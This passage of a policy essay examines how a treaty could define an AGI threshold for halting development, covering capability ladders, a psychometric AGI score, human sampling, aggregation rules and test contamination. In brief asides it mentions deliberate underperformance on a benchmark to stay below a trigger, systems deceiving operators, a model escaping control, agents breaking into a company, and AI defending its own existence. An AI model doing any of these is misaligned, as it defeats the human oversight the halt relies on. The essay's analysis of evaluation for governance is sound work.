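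Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and co-author of both papers, uses simpler terms in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). "Minimal AGI" is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarizes Legg's "full AGI" as covering the entire range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expected full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI.

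Yet the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Legg co-directs, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). That sounds like Full AGI. If a treaty adopted "AGI" in Google DeepMind's sense without specifying which definition it meant, the parties could disagree by several years about when to halt. Legg does not appear to think a 2026 model meets either definition, since he said in September that it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived.

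### Which people to test

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) dismisses "human-level intelligence" as a sociological comparison, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities. For a treaty, it is enough for the parties to choose a sample of people and record how they chose it.

The size of that sample depends heavily on the standard. If a system beats all five people in a random sample on one task, the parties can be 95% confident that it beats at least half the population, because a system that beat exactly half would beat all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). They would need a sample of 299 people to be equally confident that it beats at least 99% of the population, and about three million to be equally confident that it beats all but one in a million. The sample would need to be even larger if the system lost to a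 few of the people in it.

**An unskilled adult** is the cheapest standard. Survey firms and national statistics offices could recruit the sample, and the OECD already tests reading, arithmetic and problem solving among adults in about 30 countries, though not in China. But the standard is too low to be much use for triggering a halt now, since Morris and colleagues thought chatbots had reached it in 2023. Requiring a secondary education, as Burnell and colleagues do, raises it somewhat. The parties would still have to decide how many people to test from each country.

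**The median skilled adult** is harder to sample because each skill needs its own group, such as nurses for triage and accountants for auditing. Licensing boards have exam results for some professions, and employers could lend staff for others. But some skills, such as settling a quarrel between colleagues, have no licensing board, so testers would have to decide who is skilled. A strict definition of "skilled" raises the median and delays the halt, so a state with a leading AI company has a reason to argue for a strict definition.

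*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AGI to mean roughly median human-level intelligence and treats intelligence as a continuum, so it doesn't need a precise threshold. A treaty does need one, because on any given day its parties are either allowed to continue development or not.

**A top expert** is easier to find by reputation than by random sampling. Chess federations rank their players, and mathematical olympiads publish their medallists. But many of the best people at AI research and hacking work for AI companies or intelligence agencies. A company has a stake in how its employees score, and a government may not want to reveal what its best hackers can do. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

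Outperforming **all people together** is a stricter standard than Morris and colleagues' Superhuman level, which only requires a system to outperform every person individually. No sample of people can represent humanity working together, so testers would have to use problems that humanity has failed to solve.

OpenAI has announced a solution to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But AGI Society points out that an internal model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it, so a treaty body would have to decide which system to credit. Unsolved problems with checkable answers are also much easier to find in mathematics than in fields such as nursing or diplomacy.

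OpenAI's last stage uses **an organization** as the standard, but organizations range from village bakeries to the Pentagon. A fair test would have several similar firms carry out the same project as the AI, perhaps building and maintaining software for a year. The treaty body could hire contractors to do this, but it could probably afford only a few, which would make the result easy to dispute.

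This standard does cover a case that the others miss, in which thousands of copies of a model only as good as a median worker might together do things that no individual could. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. A trigger that compares one copy of a model with one person could miss such a society, so inspectors should test the whole group even if the human standard is an individual.

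### One score, different verdicts

Suppose the task is to find errors planted in commercial contracts, and an AI system scores 75 out of 100. Suppose also that scores in each group of people follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the scores spread. The share of the group that the system beats is then Φ((75 − μ)/σ), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. With invented but plausible figures, the results are:

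| People tested | μ | σ | Share the system beats | Passes at 50th percentile? | Passes at 99th? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers without tools | 60 | 12 | 89% | Yes | No |
| Adults with a secondary education, without tools | 40 | 15 | 99% | Yes | Yes, just |
| Contract lawyers with their usual software | 80 | 8 | 27% | No | No |

Compared with unaided lawyers, the system's score of 75 makes it Competent. It is less than half a point short of Expert, so the marking of one borderline answer could decide its level, and it would need about 88 to be Exceptional. The same score would reach the 99th percentile if the testers sampled adults in general, but would fall below the 50th if the lawyers could use their software.

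Burnell and colleagues say that people in the sample should at least have the same tools as the AI. If the system also had the lawyers' software and its score rose to 90, it would again beat 89% of them. But if the tools include AI, lawyers could consult a model as good as the one being tested and copy its answers. The human standard would then rise with every new model, and the halt might never come.

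Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people an AI is compared with should have AI tools. They suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, which makes sense for deciding whether to allow the car on the road. For a halt, the parties would do better to choose a date and compare AI with people who have only the tools available then.

The software around the AI system can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. If a treaty had set the threshold at 80%, development would have had to stop only if the model was tested with the adapter. The treaty should use the higher score, because it shows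 what the model can do.

### Ladders as halt criteria

A ladder's main advantage is that it gives negotiators a shared vocabulary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2024 that people would probably not agree on even the year when AGI arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. With a ladder, negotiators can at least debate a more specific question, such as whether a system is Competent or Expert at a particular task. The ladder also makes the proposed laws easier to compare. A system that can "match" human performance is roughly Competent if the humans are skilled adults. The phrase "significantly outperform all humans" sets a higher bar than even the top level, Superhuman, which a system reaches by beating the best person by any margin.

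Using several levels also allows for graded warnings. Morris and colleagues associate Expert systems with mass job displacement, and expect many extreme risks, including systems that deceive their operators, to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. A treaty could therefore require notification at the Competent level and inspections at the Expert level, and halt development before the Exceptional level. That would work only if systems spent long enough at each level for governments to respond. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be uneven, and that a system able to learn new skills may advance especially fast.

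The most serious weakness of the levels is that Morris and colleagues deliberately didn't propose a test suite for them. They leave open which tasks to include and what share a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%. Until somebody defines "most cognitive tasks", two governments could apply the same percentile to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

Their rule for showing that a system has not reached a level is also easy to exploit. Someone need only identify tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. That is reasonable for researchers, but a company facing a halt would have every reason to keep looking for such tasks, and would probably find some. The benchmark that Morris and colleagues envisage would also keep adding tasks, which would make it harder for companies to train for the test, but rival states could dispute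 each revision.

Uneven abilities make this worse. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that they could lead systems to meet different definitions of AGI at very different times. A model could be Exceptional at programming and persuasion, which might let it escape control, but stay at Emerging overall because it did badly on most other tasks. It would then be well below the level that triggers a halt. Morris and colleagues recognize part of this danger, noting that a system might be dangerous if it learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

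Human percentiles are also of little use for measuring abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the example of lidar, which senses distance with lasers and which some AI systems already have. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and question whether humans are general enough to serve as the model for general intelligence. Their objection is stronger against AGI as a scientific concept than against its use in a treaty, because people who want a halt fear that AI will outmatch humans, whether or not humans are general.

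Other scales specify numbers. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a "Self-Improving AI", among other conditions, to keep its measured rate of improvement above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. An inspector could check this without recruiting human subjects. But the next level, "Baby AGI", requires the rate to reach a fixed threshold that someone must publish before each audit period, so rival states would still have to agree on who chooses it.

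## Scoring general intelligence with tests modelled on human psychometrics

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, provides a set of tests, which Google DeepMind's levels of AGI lacked. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth ("versatility") and depth ("proficiency") of its cognitive abilities. It scores a system from 0 to 100% using tests of memory, reasoning, vision and other abilities that psychologists measure in people. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Gary Marcus, who opposes the US bill; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the tests. Negotiators could write such a score into a treaty, for example by requiring a halt when any system reaches 95%.

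### The theory of human abilities behind the score

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Psychologists developed it by giving many people many different tests and looking at which scores go together. People who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of facts, so the theory puts both under one broad ability, acquired knowledge. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains, the theory has three levels, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a set of broad abilities in the middle and a general factor, g, at the top. The general factor reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory.

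One of McGrew's versions has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and some of them are physical, such as smell, touch and coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues don't require AGI to have a body, so they drop most of the physical abilities and arrange the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
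|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer exam questions in science and history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hold a list, picture or sound in mind and change it | 2 | 4 |
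| Long-term memory storage | Recall a name learned two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say whether a filmed event is physically possible | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Compare two numbers as fast as a person can | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

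### How a system earns points

Testers divide the 10 points in each domain among narrower abilities, and most of the points are all or nothing. A system earns both points for science if it gets the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit, and a top grade in the third subject adds no points. It gets none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts unless, without searching the internet, it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions.

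Testers measure the ability to find the rule behind a pattern with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle test in which people pick the missing piece of a visual pattern. A system gets no points for scoring below the median person, one point for scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two for scoring at or above the 90th. Testers give the puzzles once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions, for a maximum of four points. GPT-5 got two. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that leading models do better than most people when given the puzzles as text, but worse than most people when given them as images. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition.

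The tests of memory storage take longer. A tester might show the system several faces with names, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, then open a new session and ask for the names. The tester must also turn off search and other outside tools so the system can't look up the names.

### What GPT-5 lacked, and the scores of later models

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with 19 of those points coming from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Its scores did not improve in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the 43 points it still lacked.

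Khoja and Hiscott assessed how hard each missing point would be to gain and expected ordinary engineering to supply nearly all of them. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. The exception was memory storage, because models stop learning when their training ends. Khoja and Hiscott thought fixing this would take a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A treaty would also have to cover unreleased models, which could reach that score sooner.

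The official website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so no 2026 model had an official score. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard that tracks industry-wide progress toward AGI under this definition, but gave no AGI scores for individual models.

The benchmark results that companies publish are not enough to calculate a score. When AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, it found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 drew a lot of attention, but the closest match to that test in the definition is a card-sorting task, worth one point out of 100, in which a system has to notice that the rules have changed. A treaty body that wanted Astra's score would have to run most of the tests itself.

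### Using a percentage as a halt line

Halting at 100% would follow the definition most literally, but Khoja and Hiscott use 95% as their threshold for AGI. To reach 95%, a system can lose only five points, so it must score at least five out of ten in every domain, whereas it can reach 90% with no long-term memory storage if it gets every other point. If Khoja and Hiscott are right that memory is the one hard problem left, models could stay at or just below 90% for a long time, and choosing 95% rather than 90% could delay the halt by years.

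Adopting an outside theory has an advantage in a negotiation. Aguilera Briones points out that the people proposing the definition can't revise the theory, which helps to anchor the threshold. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which proposes another framework for evaluating AI, notes that psychologists continually reorganize the theory as research advances. A treaty would need to name a particular version. Aguilera Briones also finds that many decisions remain open even once the theory is fixed, including how to adapt the human tests, treat memory, and weight the domains.

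Negotiators would first have to agree on the test items. The published ones are mostly illustrations, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to grade the same system and reach their own estimates. That is useful for public debate but would be disastrous for a treaty, where one estimate might be 94% and another 96%. They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and tied to particular cultures. In one task, the system hears the opening of "White Christmas" and has to give the next word. China would surely want questions drawn from its own schools and songs, and somebody would have to show that the two sets were equally hard.

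The passing marks need as much attention as the questions. Visual reasoning is worth two points, and a system must score above 80% on five benchmarks to get them, including one that tests whether it can read the hands of a clock. A system that scored 95% on the other four and 79% on clocks would get no points for visual reasoning, so deliberately underperforming on one benchmark would be an easy way to lower the total score. Partial credit would remove some of these sudden jumps, but negotiators would then have to agree on more numbers.

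**Secrecy** is hard to arrange. The paper uses two private sets of Raven's puzzles, but many of the datasets it names are public. Even secret questions have to be given to the model, and if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can keep a copy of them. Inspectors would therefore need either fresh questions for each test or control of the computers. Fresh questions have to be tried out on people to check that they are as hard as the old ones, and any of those people could leak them.

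The treaty would also need a rule for **retesting**, since a system near the line may pass one day and fail the next. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of passing each time it takes the test. If a single pass triggers a halt and inspectors test it ten times, the chance of a halt is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the treaty allows two attempts and requires the system to pass both, the chance is 4%. Both rules sound reasonable, but a country with the leading company would prefer the second.

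Changing the rules on tools and external memory could change the score by up to 14 points, because testers turn off outside tools when scoring memory storage (ten points) and avoidance of made-up facts (four points). Many AI products already keep notes on their users or search the internet before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses. A model that rereads a huge file of notes every time it needs a fact is using its working memory to make up for a missing long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues expected this approach to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

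There is a good case for scoring a model without tools if the aim is to understand how its mind differs from a person's. But a halt is meant to prevent harm, and a system that can carry out a month-long plan with a notebook poses much the same danger as one that relies on its own memory. The treaty should therefore use the higher score, as with GPT-6 Astra's adapter, and inspectors could report the score without tools separately.

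The parties need to decide on the scoring rules in advance. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3, revised five metrics after Astra's launch. Such revisions are normal in research, but if a halt depended on the result, one side would accuse the other of changing the rules to get the answer it wanted.

### Whether human categories fit machines

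CHC theory summarizes how abilities vary among people, and nobody knew in advance that they would vary in the same way among machines. Researchers have tried to find out by treating each language model as if it were a person taking a set of tests. In the simplest version of this analysis, a model's score on test *i* is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

where g is the model's general ability, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on g, and eᵢ is everything else. If the scores are standardized, λᵢ² is the share of the variation among models on that test that g accounts for.

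*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early study of 29 models, found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (skill at predicting text). The average correlation between tasks was a moderate 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Some of the best models at predicting text were mediocre at reasoning.

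David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a much stronger general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), which used 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, so the factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores (0.81² ≈ 0.66). Reading, writing and specialized knowledge formed a separate, smaller factor. Larger models scored higher on both factors, with diminishing returns.

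Later studies found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, but the exact figure doesn't mean much with so few models and tests.

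There is fairly good evidence that some language models are better than others on tests of all kinds. This supports the AGI score less than it might seem to, because factor analysis can only find patterns in the differences between models' scores. If every model scores zero on a test, that test can't correlate with any other, and the general factor (g) will contain no information about it. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on memory storage. A model could have a much higher g than other models and still be unable to store new memories.

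In people, the correlations also mean that evaluators can often test a few domains and infer the rest. An employer who learns that an applicant is excellent at calculus, for example, can safely assume that the applicant can remember new information. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person. Evaluators therefore can't rely on the same inference with a machine.

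*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that CHC tests are incompatible with language models. All eight models in its study got every question right on a 50-item test of knowledge. The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at about 10⁻¹²⁰ and concludes that the scores reveal nothing about what the models can do. But that figure assumes the models tossed a coin for each answer, and models that knew the material would all get perfect scores. The test was too easy to rank the models, though a halt trigger only has to establish whether a system passes.

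The same paper attributes any general factor in language models to their training data, their architecture, how they split text into pieces and how prompts are worded. Those causes are plausible, and some clearly differ from whatever produces g in people. The tests could still measure a real ability, since a system that can solve unfamiliar problems can do so whatever the cause.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have anticipated some of this. They note that reasoning tests strongly predict how people do on other mental tests but may not do so for AI, so they give reasoning no extra weight. In effect, they use CHC theory as a checklist of things an educated adult can do. This is reasonable and doesn't require machines to have a g of their own. But decades of IQ research give the checklist little support, because they show that the ten abilities are important for describing people. That is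 weaker evidence that a machine with nine of them is 90% of the way to general intelligence.

### The case for equal weights

The paper gives each domain a weight of 10% to prioritize breadth and because it is unclear which abilities matter most in AI. It accepts that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights have a political advantage, since under any other scheme each country would be tempted to argue for weights that favored its own companies.

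The scores also depend on the choice of ten domains. McGrew's list of 16 abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while the definition follows a later version of the theory that separates them. If they were merged and the resulting nine domains were weighted equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 61%. A system that got everything right except memory storage would rise from 90% to 94%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* keeps only five domains based on the theory, which would also change the scores.

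The weights within domains are harder to defend. Planning a sequence of actions is worth one point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse or judging which of two musical notes is higher. Equal weights might be fair if the aim is to describe the breadth of human ability, but someone worried about losing control of AI would care far more about planning.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside it. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but has no memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* replaces the simple average with a formula that penalizes uneven scores.

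### Leaked questions and training for the test

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then repeat an answer without being able to work it out. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the problems in a test without having seen them, but its developer trained it on 40% of the questions and it has memorized all of those. Its expected score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. If the passing mark is 80%, the model would be expected to pass, whereas without the leak it would be expected to fail.

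Evaluators can check for memorization by rewording the questions or writing new ones of the same kind, as the definition recommends. If the score then falls from 82% to 70%, memorization probably explains the drop. The definition also specifies each ability by a kind of task instead of a particular dataset, and treats good results on most datasets as necessary but not sufficient evidence of the ability, so testers can switch to better tests as they appear.

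Training on similar puzzles is harder to deal with than leaked answers. A company could generate millions of patterns like those in Raven's test and train a model on them until it excelled. The model would then pass even if the questions were new. It might have become better at reasoning, or only at Raven's puzzles, just as a person can practice for an IQ test without becoming more intelligent. To find out which, testers would have to give it quite different reasoning tests.

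Companies now want high scores, so they have a reason to be careless about test questions leaking into training data. If a high score halted their work, they would want to keep the questions out, and contamination would mostly cause false alarms. A company whose model reached 96% could also try to avoid the halt by claiming that the model had merely memorized the answers, and inspectors would need enough unused questions to prove otherwise.

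### Danger below 100%

A system could be dangerous while scoring well below the threshold for general intelligence, because none of the ten domains directly tests programming, hacking, laboratory skill or persuasion. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed programming and hacking skills, which would not have added to their scores.

A text-only system with no lasting memory shows the size of the problem most clearly. It would lose all 30 points for vision, hearing and memory storage, eight of the ten for working memory, and a few more for tasks that involve pictures or a mouse. It couldn't reach 60%, even if it were better than every living expert at anything people can do in writing. Such a system could write malicious software, design experiments, run AI research through code and send convincing emails, but a trigger set at 95% would not apply to it.

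Hendrycks and colleagues, who devised the AGI score, warn that several kinds of strategically important AI could arrive before or after AGI. These include AI that can create pandemic viruses, AI that can attack power grids and other infrastructure, and AI that can sustain itself and defend its own existence. Another is "recursive AI", which can do all AI research and development without people and so might lead to superintelligence. A country that used the AGI score as its only trigger would be ignoring this warning. Lowering the threshold to 50% wouldn't solve the problem, because GPT-5 passed that level in 2025 and the score still wouldn't distinguish an AI that is skilled at hacking from one that is good at transcribing speech.

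### Why the score can't identify superintelligence

In the paper, a perfect score represents one "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, not someone who merely has a degree. Full marks on Raven's puzzles require a result at or above the 90th percentile, so at least nine in ten people would fall short of 100% on that test alone.

This is a demanding standard for a person, but the score does not measure ability above it. The hardest mathematics in the tests is at about undergraduate level, and GPT-5 already had all ten points, so the more advanced OpenAI model behind the company's proposed Navier–Stokes solution could score no higher. Similarly, a system earns a point for reading as fast as an educated adult and nothing extra for reading a thousand times faster. A system roughly equal to a good student and a system that could outthink every government on Earth could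 both score 100%.

A treaty that banned only superintelligence would therefore need a different test with much harder problems. The AGI score could serve as an early warning, but the warning might come late. If recursive AI arrived before AGI, a system scoring perhaps 70% could already be building its successor.

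## Deciding what "most domains" means when abilities are uneven

A system that scores 70% might be fairly good at everything, or excellent at seven things and useless at three. Today's leading models are closer to the second case. Their abilities are jagged, meaning they far exceed people on some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. S. 5493, the American bill, would ban systems that beat people in "most" domains or tasks. Whether it covers a jagged system depends on how one divides ability into domains and combines the results.

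The phrase "jagged frontier" became popular through a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Using GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on tasks within the model's ability, but worsened it on a task chosen to be just beyond that ability.

### How uneven the leading models are

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. That same month, researchers at Google published a test on which leading models sometimes miscounted coffee mugs.

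For that test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows some mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions cover 20 elementary skills and come in families of four close variants, so a model can't do well by getting lucky with one wording.

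The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the models' average fell to 86%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

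These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and kept it only if the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Occasional independent errors could explain most of the drop from 97% to 86%, since a model that gets each of four questions right 97% of the time would get all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

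The choice between the two figures still matters for a trigger. If the pass mark for elementary skills were 90%, the top five models would pass on single tries, but on average they would fail on consistency. People also make mistakes, so a treaty that demanded consistency from AI would have to measure it in people too. The single-try figure is usually the better guide to danger, because an agent that can check its work and try again often needs to succeed only once.

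Weak spots can also disappear quickly. The ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had come close to a perfect score with its adapter, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with an adapter. But GPT-6 Astra got only 38.6% with the standard software and a medium reasoning setting, so the same model can look well below or well above human level on the same test, depending on the setup.

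SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has had a similar history. Its makers have struck out the sentence on its website saying that ordinary people outperformed every model. The last comparison in that text put people at 83.7% and Claude Fable at 81.9%. Only nine people took the test, so the gap was never strong evidence that people were ahead.

Office chores remain harder for AI agents. ShellBench tests them on 100 tasks, such as reconciling expenses and booking venues, in workspaces cluttered with old records. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5%. A treaty body would need people's results on the same tasks before it could call that a failure, since people also make clerical mistakes.

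Testers also can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to find the gaps. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on the six trivia topics that were easiest for models and the six that were hardest. The models scored higher than the people on the first group and lower on the second. People's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, but on unfamiliar topics the models did little better than guessing, even on beginner questions. Five people make a small sample, but the pattern suggests that a model can get a high score for general knowledge despite having almost no knowledge of entire topics, and that testers won't find those topics by making the questions harder.

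### One profile under several rules

Suppose testers score a system in ten domains as a percentage of the human standard and cap each score at 100. The system gets 100 in eight domains, 60 in the ninth and 10 in the tenth. An aggregation rule is the formula that turns these scores into one verdict, and four common rules give very different results:

- Count of domains passed: 8 of 10
- Arithmetic mean: (8 × 100 + 60 + 10) ÷ 10 = 87
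- Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the tenth root): (100⁸ × 60 × 10)^(1/10) ≈ 75.5
- Minimum: 10

The system matches people in "most domains" whether "most" means more than half or more than three-quarters. It is far from matching them in "all domains", because it falls short in two and reaches only a tenth of the human standard in one of them. A treaty would stop development if it set the line at an average of 85, but not at 90.

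If scores weren't capped and the system were five times as good as people at mathematics, it would score 500 there and its arithmetic mean would be 127, well above the human standard, even though it was still nearly helpless in one domain. Capping prevents this but, as with the AGI score, hides how far the system exceeds people. Under a law that requires a system to "exceed" people, a capped score of 100 doesn't show whether the system has passed, so testers should keep the uncapped results.

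A large gap in points may also close quickly. If the tenth domain improved as fast as the winning scores on ARC-AGI-2, the system could go from far below the "all domains" threshold to almost meeting it within a year. A government that tracked only the minimum score would see a low number for a long time and then have very little warning.

### Splitting and merging domains

No one has found a natural list of domains, so someone has to choose where one ends and the next begins. Suppose the two weak domains in the example are vision and long-term memory. One official could divide each into five, perhaps separating faces from maps in vision and names from routes in memory. Another could merge them into one and average their scores. The table assumes that each part of a divided domain has the same score as the whole.

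| Rule | Original 10 domains | Weak domains split into 5 each (18 domains) | Weak domains merged (9 domains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains passed | 8 of 10 | 8 of 18 | 8 of 9 |
| Arithmetic mean | 87 | 64 | 93 |
| Geometric mean | 75 | 46 | 89 |
| Minimum | 10 | 10 | 35 |

The system is the same in every column. Splitting its weak domains reduces the share in which it exceeds people from a clear majority to less than half, so a ban on systems that exceed people in most domains would no longer cover it. Merging the weak domains raises its average score above 90. This kind of split doesn't change the minimum score, but in practice the parts of a domain would have different scores, so splitting would usually lower the minimum.

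Real scores are just as sensitive to weighting. GPT-5 gets 60% for hearing on the AGI score because Hendrycks and colleagues give a lot of weight to recognizing speech and voices, which it does well. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati calculates that the figure falls to 33% if all five parts of the domain count equally, since GPT-5 scored zero on the other three.

Counting tasks instead of domains makes the problem worse, because there is no limit to how many tasks somebody can list. Almost any language model would count as superhuman at "most tasks" on a list with a thousand kinds of document and ten kinds of manual work. S. 5493 refers to "domains or tasks", so each side in court could count whichever suits it. A treaty should fix the list and the weights in an annex, preferably before anyone has tested the systems they will apply to.

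### Penalizing weak domains

Fourati objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another without limit. Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. If sᵢ is the score in domain *i* as a fraction of the human standard and there are *n* domains, then

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At p = 0 the formula doesn't work as written, but its limit is the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The final measure is the average value of Mₚ as p runs from −1 to 1:

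Coherence score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ Mₚ dp

For the ten-domain example, Mₚ falls from 87% at p = 1 to about 75% at p = 0 and 51% at p = −1, and the coherence score is about 73%. The penalty is fairly mild because the weakest score is 10%. It is far harsher when a score is zero. GPT-4's total on the AGI score drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 57%, a point less than the figure Fourati used.)

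A single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of the human standard. The choice of floor greatly affects the result. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, and its geometric mean is 16% with Fourati's floor but would be about 39% with a floor of 1%. No test can distinguish a system with a millionth of a person's memory from one with none, so the parties to a treaty would be arguing about a floor that nobody can measure.

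The measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Fourati lists 17 benchmark scores for several models from 2025. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% against 57%) but a lower harmonic mean (11% against 17%). Two tests account for most of the difference in harmonic mean. GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% on a set of very hard contest mathematics problems, where Claude scored 1.6%, and 3.5% on a test of finding things on a screen, where Claude scored 36.2%. The gap of 0.6 percentage points in mathematics probably reveals little about how general either model is, but it gets a lot of weight because the harmonic mean is so sensitive to low scores.

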